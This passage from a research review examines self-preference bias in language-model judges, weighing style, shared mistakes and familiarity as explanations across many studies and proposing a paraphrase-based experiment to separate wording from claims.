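| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

The raw rates are close together, but only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own wrong answers over those of other models. The two smaller judges favoured the other models' wrong answers. The t-test was one-sided, testing only for a positive surplus, and it gave both smaller judges a p-value of 1.000, which means that their negative surpluses are too large to be explained by chance.

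These judges may have preferred the substitutes because stronger models argued for their wrong answers more convincingly. The results for individual rivals fit this idea. If the substitutes came from the same five models as in the original experiment, only the three stronger models could have supplied them when one small judge faced the other. Those pairings gave by far the most negative surpluses, −15.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and −12.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

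The same reasoning could explain a positive surplus for Llama-4-Scout, since some of its substitutes would have come from weaker models. But its surplus stayed between 5.8 and 8.0 points against all four rivals, even though the available substitute models would have changed each time. A difference in quality is therefore less likely to explain the whole surplus.

The test somewhat overstates the certainty of these results. It covers 2,146 cases for Llama-4-Scout, but QuALITY has only 2,086 validation questions, so some questions must appear more than once with different rivals. The judge's own answer is the same each time, so the cases are not independent. With four rivals, this could at most double the standard error. Doubling it would raise the upper limit on Llama-4-Scout's p-value from the reported 0.0001 to about 0.03, so the surplus is probably real.

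### Guessing and shared mistakes

The researchers mostly attribute the votes that the control removes to uncertainty. But a judge may also pick another model's wrong answer because the judge would have made the same mistake. The control then subtracts a vote that came from agreement rather than guessing.

In the simple model of the vote, the control isolates style from agreement only when the substitute makes the same wrong claim as the judge. The log-odds that the judge picks its own wrong answer are q + b + c, where b is the style term and c is the agreement term. A substitute isn't in the judge's wording, so b disappears. If the substitute makes the same wrong claim, the log-odds are q + c, and the surplus reflects only style. If it makes a different wrong claim, the judge has no reason to agree with either answer, so the log-odds are q and the surplus reflects both style and agreement.

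The following table uses the same invented values as before, with q at −0.5, and assumes that all the wrong answers are equally good. In the fourth row, half of the substitutes make the same mistake as the judge.

| | Style only (b = 1.5, c = 0) | Equal weights (b = c = 0.75) | Agreement only (b = 0, c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the judge's own wrong answer | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Votes for a substitute with the same wrong claim | 38% | 56% | 73% |
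| Votes for a substitute with a different wrong claim | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Surplus over a mixture of substitutes | 35 points | 26 points | 18 points |
| Surplus over substitutes with the same wrong claim | 35 points | 17 points | 0 points |

A judge that evaluates only claims can therefore have a surplus of 18 points over mixed substitutes with no preference for its own wording. It can also have a surplus of zero if every other model makes the same mistake. Neither result is much evidence about style unless we know how often the substitutes shared the judge's error.

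Shared errors should be more common on multiple-choice questions, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers, while a mathematics problem has an unlimited number. The control should therefore subtract more agreement on the multiple-choice questions, but more self-preference remained there. This is mild evidence that something besides agreement was involved, although judges might also persist in factual errors more than in calculation errors.

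Qwen2.5-72B chose substitutes over Mistral-7B's correct solutions 94.7% of the time, so some of the subtracted votes clearly weren't guesses. It may have made the same mistake as the substitutes, or Mistral-7B's solutions may have been unconvincing in some way.

The researchers also offer evidence from entropy, which measures how evenly a judge splits its probability between two answers. It is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when the split is even. Entropy for the judges' own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with entropy for the substitutes, which the researchers took as a sign that general uncertainty drives the votes. But shared mistakes would also produce a high correlation, because the judge would be equally sure of both wrong answers. Entropy also doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 70% of the time in one comparison and the substitute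 30% of the time in the other, entropy is the same in both, despite a surplus of 40 points.

### Substitutes with the same wrong answer

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers report a version of the control that comes closer to separating style from agreement. They kept only the substitutes whose final answer matched the judge's, so that only the reasoning and wording changed. In another version, they kept only substitutes from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives each judge's average surplus, in percentage points, across the mathematics, multiple-choice and programming tasks, with its standard error. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

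| Judge | Same wrong answer | Two closest models | All substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) | +4.4 (1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) | +11.6 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) | +12.8 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.1 (2.5) | +2.7 (3.8) | +0.1 (1.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.9 (2.1) | −3.8 (1.5) | −5.6 (1.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 (1.9) | −3.9 (2.4) | +0.8 (1.5) |
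| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.5 (2.3) | −0.6 (1.9) | −2.7 (1.4) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −4.1 (2.7) | +3.2 (3.8) | −6.8 (1.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) | −5.2 (1.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) | +0.5 (1.9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −9.1 (2.4) | −4.6 (2.2) | −9.6 (1.6) |

Three large judges still preferred their own answer to another model's when both gave the same wrong result. Agreement with that result can't explain their surpluses of 8 to 13 points, but style or recognition of their own writing could. For the other eight judges, the surplus was close to zero or negative, and the average over all 11 was about 0.1 points.

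Large models may also argue for a wrong answer better than most of the models that supplied the substitutes, which could explain the three positive results. When the substitutes came from models of similar accuracy, the surplus shrank to 2.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Only Qwen2.5-72B still had a surplus of more than two standard errors. The most useful comparison here would match both the wrong answer and the accuracy of the model, but the researchers don't report one.

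If all the wrong answers were equally good, matching the conclusion should reduce the surplus or leave it unchanged, because matching removes the effect of agreement. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fits this pattern, falling from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Llama-3.3-70B's tripled. The substitutes with different conclusions may have been more attractive than Llama's own wrong answers, which would have hidden some of its self-preference until those substitutes were removed.

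Responses matched on their final answer can also differ in their other claims. Two models can choose the same wrong option for different reasons, and a judge may prefer the reasons it would have given itself. The description of the matching refers to answers and option letters, so it is unclear what counted as the same wrong answer when the answer was a program.

These figures should be treated as approximate, because the column for all substitutes should match the paper's main results for the same three tasks but doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main results imply an average of 8.8 points, while the appendix gives 0.5. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

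### Reworded answers

The appendix doesn't cover QuALITY or any edited answers. The paper describes its QuALITY experiment as a test of whether synonym replacement and paraphrasing eliminate self-preference, but it reports only one surplus for each pairing of judge and rival, so the surplus can't be compared before and after an edit. Mahbub and Feng didn't use this control either, so it is unknown whether rewording reduces the surplus.

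Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had no surplus on QuALITY, yet both voted against their own wrong answers more often after the synonym edit. They may prefer their own style, but their arguments may be weaker than the substitutes', so the two effects could offset each other. Or the synonyms may have made their answers slightly worse. For Llama-4-Scout, the surplus puts a rough limit on the effect of rewording. If the substitutes were as good as its own answers, removing every trace of its style should reduce its votes for itself by no more than about 6.5 points.

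The control could also help explain why judges chose their own wrong answers more often after the rival answer was paraphrased. If the paraphrase made the rival answer worse, votes should rise for every wrong answer compared with it, including substitutes that the judge disagrees with. If matching the wording made the judge pay more attention to claims, votes should rise mainly for wrong answers that make the same claim as the judge's.

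### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

A model could also show self-preference by rejecting corrections to its work. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with a small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model judged the same edit in a new conversation, without being told who had written the draft.

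The experiment covered 85 drafts by four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts and 20.4% of the fixes to other models' drafts, a gap of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Guey and Bougault found no self-preference, but they caution that a sample of this size can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as Llama-4-Scout's surplus on QuALITY.

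The interval's upper limit of 2.7 points for self-preference is less secure than it looks, because some comparison models were stricter than others. All four models rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes to their own drafts. When other models judged the same drafts, they rejected 8.8% of the fixes to GPT-4o-mini's and 43.6% of the fixes to Llama-3.3-70B's. The negative gap may therefore be due more to a few strict outside models than to models being lenient on their own drafts. For GPT-4o-mini alone, the gap was +4.9 points and the interval reached +14.7.

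The result also provides little evidence about style. A small edit leaves nearly all of the author's wording in place, so an author that prefers its own wording has hardly any reason to reject the edit. The experiment does test whether a model defends a text because it wrote it, and these four models showed no clear sign of that. Only one of the authors' 39 rejections was explained by a preference for the original. In the others, the author pointed to a flaw in the edit, such as a name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. Some of those objections were probably fair, since the program checked only the listed instructions.

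## Evidence from studies that do not paraphrase

Researchers can learn something about style and agreement without rewording any answers, for instance by comparing texts that are equally familiar to the judge or by having several models describe the same facts. These studies avoid the risk that a paraphrase makes an answer worse, but the texts they compare often differ in both wording and claims.

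### What perplexity measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. To find the perplexity of a finished text, a researcher has the model read it and notes p, the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = 2^a, where a is the average of log₂(1/p) over all the tokens

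If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

An answer's wording and its claims both affect its perplexity. Suppose the judge that blames the weather for the ferry's delay reads two answers of 20 tokens each. The first also blames the weather but contains four words the judge would rarely use, each with a probability of 1/4. The second follows the judge's phrasing but blames the doctor, and the judge gives the word "doctor" a probability of only 1/32. If the judge gives every other token a probability of 1/2, both answers have a perplexity of about 2.3, even though the first departs from the judge's style and the second from its claim.

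A single unexpected word raises perplexity less in a longer answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, "doctor" would raise the perplexity only to 2.03, while unusual wording at the same rate throughout would still raise it to 2.3. The perplexity of a long answer therefore depends mostly on its wording, unless an unexpected claim also makes many later words less predictable.

### Familiar answers

Wataoka and colleagues studied 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. Of their eight judges, GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with the human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their main test of familiarity covers the other six judges, all small open models from 2023.

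The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judge's votes with the human votes in each group. The human votes serve as a baseline because less perplexing text may also be clearer. Four judges (two Vicuna models, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) favoured the less perplexing answer more strongly than people did. These were also the four whose votes followed perplexity in much the same way whether or not they had written the answer. Later Llama models also favoured low perplexity more than people did, but the researchers could not repeat the authorship test for them because the dataset has no human votes on their answers.

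A preference for familiar text is not enough to predict whether a judge will favour its own answers. The OpenAssistant model favoured text that was more familiar to it, as measured by lower perplexity, and its own answers were on average more familiar to it than other models' answers. Yet its overall self-preference was slightly negative, perhaps because the difference in familiarity was small.

These results suggest that a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, but they don't show whether it favours the wording or the claims. For GPT-4, the researchers lean towards style. In the individual cases they examined, the answers often differed in manner, such as whether they stated their assumptions first, rather than in clear factual errors. But the researchers couldn't measure GPT-4's perplexities, and open-ended requests leave few plain facts on which two models' answers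 could differ.

### Checking one criterion at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests judges that are given one answer and one criterion and mark whether the answer meets it. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote answers and judged them on three benchmarks. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the program has to pass. HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people. HealthBench has no answer key for new answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five large models instead.

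They measured self-preference as a ratio:

Ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

One way to measure whether a judge favours its own answers is to divide the share of its own failures that it passes by the share of unrelated models' failures that it passes. A failure here is a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that it is more lenient with its own answers. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. Seven other judges also had ratios clearly above 1, though most were below 2.5.

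GPT-5 solves most of the problems, so its remaining errors may be hard for any judge to spot. To check this, the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as a large Qwen model's. These ratios are imprecise because they come from 209 and 247 tests, but both are clearly above 1. The comparison resembles the one in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may have accepted only the mistake it would make itself.

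The researchers could measure perplexity for nine open models. For each judge, they sorted all the answers into four equal groups by perplexity. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be close to 1 within each group. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then compared the answers it recognised with those it didn't. The table gives the ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

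| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

Only LiveCodeBench shows much self-preference among the most familiar answers. The HealthBench ratio is only slightly above 1, and the IFEval ratio is slightly below 1. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own answers to be useful, and one of their intervals runs from 0 to 44. A quarter of all answers is also a broad group, and the judge's own answers may still be the most familiar ones in it. Pombal and colleagues therefore show that a coarse control for perplexity doesn't remove all self-preference, but they don't show that familiarity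 has no role.

Recognition made a large difference on LiveCodeBench and a smaller one on the other two benchmarks. On HealthBench, the judges were stricter with their own answers when they attributed them to someone else, rather than lenient with the answers they recognised. This pattern could arise without much real recognition, since a judge may attribute a program to itself simply because it has wrongly judged that the program works.

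Agreement could also explain why self-preference was stronger in programming than on IFEval. A judge that misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program may misunderstand it again when it checks the program. Checking an IFEval response for commas leaves much less room for misunderstanding. A preference for one's own wording should affect both tasks, but on IFEval the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges. But part of this difference comes from using a ratio, which can't rise far above 1 when a judge passes almost every failure. One small Gemma model passed 98.6% of its own IFEval failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures. Even if it had passed all of its own, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

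The effect of length is also hard to interpret. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.32 for the longest. The researchers think longer outputs are harder to evaluate. A long program also contains more of the judge's style and gives the judge more chances to repeat an error.

HealthBench offers a more direct comparison, because some of its criteria concern accuracy and others concern the quality of communication. If judges mainly favoured their own style, they should be especially lenient towards their own answers on the communication criteria. They were not, as the difference in self-preference between the two kinds of criterion was −0.03 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.12. The paper lists communication among the topics with the most self-preference, but that finding comes from a separate set of topic tags, and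 its interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6. A model panel also supplied the reference verdicts, so the comparison would miss any preference about communication that the models share.

On IFEval, self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria one by one. The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily beside another model's. Comparing the two also makes it easier to detect where they disagree.

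### Choices without prose

Chae and colleagues removed differences in wording by having models choose story ingredients from ready-made sentences. In the simple model of the vote, S is then zero for every comparison, so a judge's preference for its own style can't affect the scores. The judges weren't told which model had made each selection, and on average they showed little or no self-preference after the researchers adjusted for strictness and quality.

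Before adjusting for quality, Kimi K2.6 had the largest preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best, so that preference may have been largely justified.

Some judges may still favour their own choices while others mark them down. When the researchers allowed self-preference to vary from judge to judge, the average across all ten was 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.44. The typical variation around that average was 0.41 points, more than twice the average.

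If self-preference comes mostly from style, it should disappear when the style is removed, and the average result fits that prediction. The result is little evidence against agreement, because the choices were a matter of taste. It is also weaker evidence against familiarity than the researchers suggest, because they didn't measure perplexity. The judge read sentences it hadn't written, in a random order, and a model can often choose a sentence for a story even when it would not have predicted the wording.

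### What a label adds

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of authorship labels. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of selections, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge had rated the two almost equally when it saw no label. They then presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The labels named no company or model, so a famous name couldn't affect the scores.

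All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only change was higher scores with the "own" label, and for GPT-5.5 it was lower scores with the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

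Neither style nor agreement can explain this effect, but the effect suggests how recognition could matter in ordinary text. If a judge infers from the wording or the claims that it wrote an answer, this might influence its verdict as an "own" label does. The experiment doesn't show that judges do this when they aren't told who wrote the answer.

True authorship had no detectable effect in this experiment, but the design made an effect unlikely. The researchers paired selections that the judge had already rated about equally, which removed most of any preference for the content of its own selections before the judge saw the labels.

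The researchers repeated the label test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, first rewrote every proposal in a common style. The proposals then had different ideas but similar wording, which is close to what a test of agreement needs. All ten judges scored them without labels. But the researchers used those scores to form pairs of similar proposals, and did not report whether judges had favoured their own.

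The labels again changed the scores. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The drop in feasibility is hard to explain if the label simply makes judges more generous.

### Several descriptions of the same facts

In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared human and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Five language models each wrote one description of every item, then the same five chose between each model's description and a human one. The models strongly preferred model-written text.

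Żatuchin used their data to check whether a model had an extra preference for its own descriptions. All the descriptions of an item draw on the same facts, so they should differ more in wording than in claims. The results form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and an additive formula divides each cell into parts:

Share choosing the model's text = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium

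The writer effect is how attractive a model's text is to every judge. The judge effect is how much a judge favours model-written text in general. The premium applies only when a judge evaluates its own text, and would be positive if judges preferred their own way of writing to other models'.

| Texts | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to +0.053 |
| Research papers | −0.010 | −0.046 to +0.027 |
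| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to +0.121 |
| All three together | +0.019 | −0.008 to +0.046 |

A premium of 0.019 means that the judges chose their own texts 1.9 percentage points more often than the other effects would explain. To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers, treating each judge's partner as its "own" model. Seventeen of them gave a premium at least as large. Across all the data, the test would probably have detected a premium of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three.

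Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that whether models prefer the same prose is relevant to its business. If they do, one text can appeal to all of them; otherwise, separate texts would be needed. The data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis, and every rebuilt cell in the three tables matches the published value.

The result is evidence against models strongly preferring their own style, at least for these five models, all from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin puts the upper limit of the premium at 4.2 points, which is roughly 0.2 in log-odds for choices like these. That is lower than the values of b, about 0.3 to 1.5, that fit Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment.

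The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the judge chose between a model's text and a human's. The premium therefore measures only how much more the judge liked its own prose than other models' prose. If other models' texts have half of the features that a judge likes in its own, b could be around 0.4 without exceeding the limit. The judges' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions may be a preference for a style that models have in common.

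The comparison also depends on how the order of the texts affected the judges. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position alone for 72% of its own product descriptions, compared with 26% of the others. This pulled the share for its own text towards 50% and made the model appear biased against its own writing. The difference nearly vanished once Żatuchin removed the items on which the verdict changed with the order.

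### When a model's own passage states its beliefs

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), Tan, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each answer questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by a language model. The passages could differ in their facts. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to this experiment and found an own-model premium of +0.148, with an interval from +0.001 to +0.296.

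A passage that the model wrote itself repeats the model's existing beliefs in the model's own words, so both S and C are 1 in the simple model of the vote. The descriptions of products and films vary S and keep C close to zero. The agreement account predicts a larger premium for passages that also express the model's beliefs.

The 0.13 difference between the two premiums cannot simply be attributed to agreement, because the experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. The difference is also only about twice its standard error, as calculated from the two intervals. With four models there are only 24 possible assignments of judges to writers, so the published p-value of 0.042 (1 in 24) is the lowest this test can give.

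Judges can also favour text by models of their own family, which further complicates the result. Llama 2 7B preferred passages by the larger Llama 2 13B to its own. When Żatuchin added a separate premium for models of the same family, it was +0.163, not far below the +0.203 for a model's own text. Either premium could reflect shared beliefs or shared habits of writing.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) also studied retrieval, in which a model reads passages from a search before it answers. According to Żatuchin's summary of *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, they found self-preference when the instructions concerned style, but not when the instructions concerned facts. Agreement should matter most when a model has to decide which facts to accept, so this contrast supports the style explanation, but only if the passages disagreed about the facts.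 If both gave the right answer, agreement could not have favoured either one. The instructions may also change how much a model's choice depends on wording.

This finding seems to conflict with the preference for self-written passages in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The difference could come from the passages, the models or the wording of the task, and Żatuchin's analysis doesn't test these possibilities.

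### Models that make the same mistakes

If a judge accepts claims it would make itself, it should also accept them from other models. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models that behave like them, for instance by making the same mistakes.

This is more direct evidence for the agreement explanation than a judge's preference for its own answers is. The judge didn't write the answers it favoured, and shared mistakes concern what an answer claims rather than how it is worded. But models can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, which may also teach them to write alike. To separate these causes, a researcher would need models that share errors but not style, or answers edited to change either the errors or the style while keeping the other.

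Pombal and colleagues found shared errors among judges too. On some criteria, the answers of all 12 models failed, so a judge could go wrong only by passing one. If judges made these errors independently, they would pass the same answers no more often than chance predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the overlap was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. Shared beliefs could cause this overlap, but so could mistakes in the answers that any reader would find hard to see.

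In their study, GPT-OSS 120B passed its own failed programs about six times as often as those of unrelated models, and it passed those of GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, about nine times as often. If it favoured only its own wording, it should have been most lenient with its own programs. The two models may reason about code in similar ways, but GPT-5 also made few errors, and those may have been the hardest to detect.

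### Judges from the same family

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference without letting any judge grade its own answers. They used models from four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts.

One might measure the preference by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had almost none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's were the weakest, so the comparison mixes bias with quality. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, much as Ansari and colleagues did:

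Family preference = support for a family's answers from its own judge − average support for the same answers from the other three judges

By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family: Gemma by 8.4 points, Yi and Qwen by 7.6 each, and Llama by 3.4. The preference didn't shrink when the researchers took into account human verdicts on the pairs where two annotators agreed. The annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so some differences in quality may remain unaccounted for.

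The true preference could also be larger. In 55% of pairs, the judges changed their verdict when the answers were swapped, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. Counting them as ties removes the effect of position, but it also removes any family preference in them. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average preference was 21 points rather than 6.7. That figure isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges contributed many more consistent verdicts than others.

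Familiarity seems to be part of the explanation. A judge gave each token of its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens from other families. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated family preference fell by 61%, or from about 7 points to 3 for an evenly matched pair. They caution that this fall does not measure how much of the preference familiarity causes.

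The researchers calculated predictability from only the first 400 characters of each answer. An opening often shows a model's style, such as whether it greets the user or starts with a heading, before most of the answer's claims appear. The measure may therefore reflect style more than one based on the whole answer would. If so, later claims could account for some of the remaining preference. But many answers begin with their conclusion, and the researchers didn't test other lengths.

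The descriptions of products, papers and films show no such family preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models from the same company, and each chose the other's text slightly less often than the additive formula predicts. If judges favour answers they agree with, this may be because all the texts described the same facts, which left related models few claims to agree about. But one pair of models is too little evidence to establish this, and the formula can't separate the effect of a shared developer from the effect of model size.

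## Designing an experiment that varies wording and claims separately

Mahbub and Feng came close to varying wording and claims separately when they swapped two models' explanations, but the swap also changed the arguments. A cleaner experiment would present the same claims and reasons in both styles, as the four ferry texts do. Its results would depend on how well the texts were rewritten, because rewriting can leave traces of the original author, add the paraphraser's own habits, drop details or change a claim.

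### Traces of the original author

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a text. With 10,000 training texts per model, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the texts and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was still 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but it fell to 58.1% when GPT-4o mini summarised each text in one paragraph.

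Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning helps identify a model more than exact word choice does. Models do differ in content; GPT-4o, for example, tends to give more detail than Claude. But a paraphrase can also keep much of the original wording. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) identified which of eight models wrote a text 81.4% of the time before any rewriting and 71.9% after a full paraphrase. When they also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and some words from the start and end of each text, accuracy fell to 55.9%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Word choice remained the most informative of the four types of feature they compared, identifying the model 53.9% of the time on its own.

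Traces of a text's source may survive paraphrasing even when nobody can see them. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) gave two copies of the same model different hidden signatures by slightly altering their internal activity as they wrote. The researchers then fed the finished texts back into the unaltered model, and a classifier used its internal activity to tell the signatures apart 99.1% of the time. The classifier was still right 89.3% of the time after the texts had been rewritten by DIPPER, a model built to paraphrase several sentences at once. These signatures were artificial, so the result is only indirect evidence about how much natural style survives a paraphrase.

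All these classifiers had training that a judge doesn't get, and a judge might not respond to the same traces. Still, a researcher who has paraphrased two answers can't assume that they no longer differ in style.

### What rewriting adds and changes

Ardoin and colleagues also found signs that a paraphraser adds its own style. In a separate test of distinguishing human from model writing, their method was less accurate when DIPPER had rewritten both the human and the model texts than when it had rewritten only the model's. They think the paraphrased human texts had started to look machine-written. So if an experimenter paraphrases only one of two answers, a judge's vote may change because the paraphraser's style was added rather than because the original writer's style was removed.

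Small changes in wording can also change a claim. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that dropping "not" from a piece of advice reverses it. Replacing "chihuahua" with "dog" does less damage. If someone has a sick chihuahua, it is still true that they have a sick dog, but the paraphrase no longer specifies the breed, a detail that might have won votes.

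Rewriting that hides the author well may also lose a lot of content. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the hardest texts to identify were summaries, which leave out detail.

### Choosing questions and listing claims

The experiment needs questions with known answers, such as those in QuALITY, that only one of the two models, the judge or its rival, answered correctly. The main set contains questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right. A second set, with the judge right and the rival wrong, would show how much style and agreement also affect legitimate self-preference.

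A judge's wrong answer can be a random error rather than one it gives consistently. The researcher could check this by giving the judge each question ten times, with the options in different orders. If the judge picks the same wrong answer nine times, that answer is clearly stable. If it picks it only four times, it may not rate that answer as correct when it sees it again. Agreement should therefore affect the judge's verdicts more on questions where its answer is stable, and the experiment can test this too.

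The next step is to list what each answer claims, separately from how it is worded. For the ferry, the lists might look like this:

| | Judge's answer | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The weather delayed the ferry. | The captain was waiting for the doctor. |
| Reasons | It had rained earlier. | He kept looking up the road. He cast off as soon as she arrived. |
| Certainty | No doubt expressed | No doubt expressed |

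The rival's answer gives two reasons and the judge's gives one. The researcher should keep that difference, because it is part of what makes the rival's case better and belongs in the quality term, q. The reasons stay with the claim in either style, unlike in Mahbub and Feng's swap.

### Putting a fixed answer into a given style

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, developed a useful method while studying why judges often prefer answers in English to answers in other languages. They suspected that the English answers might simply be more familiar to the judges, so they needed to measure the perplexity of fixed multiple-choice answers. But an answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased it differently. They therefore put each answer into the model's own style first, which they call style fusion:

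1. The model answers the question briefly without seeing the options.
2. GPT-4.1 receives this answer along with one correct and one incorrect option. It writes two responses that express the two options in the style of the model's answer. The responses must be identical except for the words that state the option, which GPT-4.1 marks with tags.
3. The researchers calculate perplexity for the marked words only.

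GPT-4.1 writes a draft, then goes through a checklist before giving its final version. For example, it checks that the unmarked words don't give away the answer, that features such as bold type remain, and that it hasn't invented a style of its own.

Both options share the same surrounding wording, so they should differ only in what they claim. But an example in the paper shows how this can fail. Asked what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible, the model had answered that the action is acceptable in itself, "regardless of its consequences". GPT-4.1 treated that phrase as style and kept it in both responses, so the incorrect option contradicted itself by describing an action as permissible only because of its effects, "regardless of its consequences". Zhou and colleagues had too many responses to check by hand, and they acknowledge that some mismatch in style may remain.

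The phrase carried over because the style sample answered the same question. An experiment on self-preference could use several of the judge's answers to other questions, which would show how the judge writes without making any claim about the ferry. An outside model, from neither the judge's family nor the rival's, would write all four texts from the lists, imitating the judge's samples in two and the rival's in the other two. A second outside model could write another set to test whether the results depend on which model writes the texts.

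Each text would then have gone through exactly one rewrite, including the formal weather answer, which has the judge's claim in the judge's wording. If the judge's original answer were used there instead, it would be the only text without traces of the outside writer. The original answers belong in a separate comparison. If the judge votes very differently on the two originals than on their rewritten versions, the rewriting has changed something that affects its votes.

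### Checking meaning and style

To check meaning, a reader has to confirm both that each text contains everything on its list, which catches lost details, and that the list contains everything in the text, which catches additions such as "regardless of its consequences". A language model could do this first, with people checking a random sample and all doubtful cases. If one of the four texts fails, the researcher should correct it or drop all four, so that every condition keeps the same questions.

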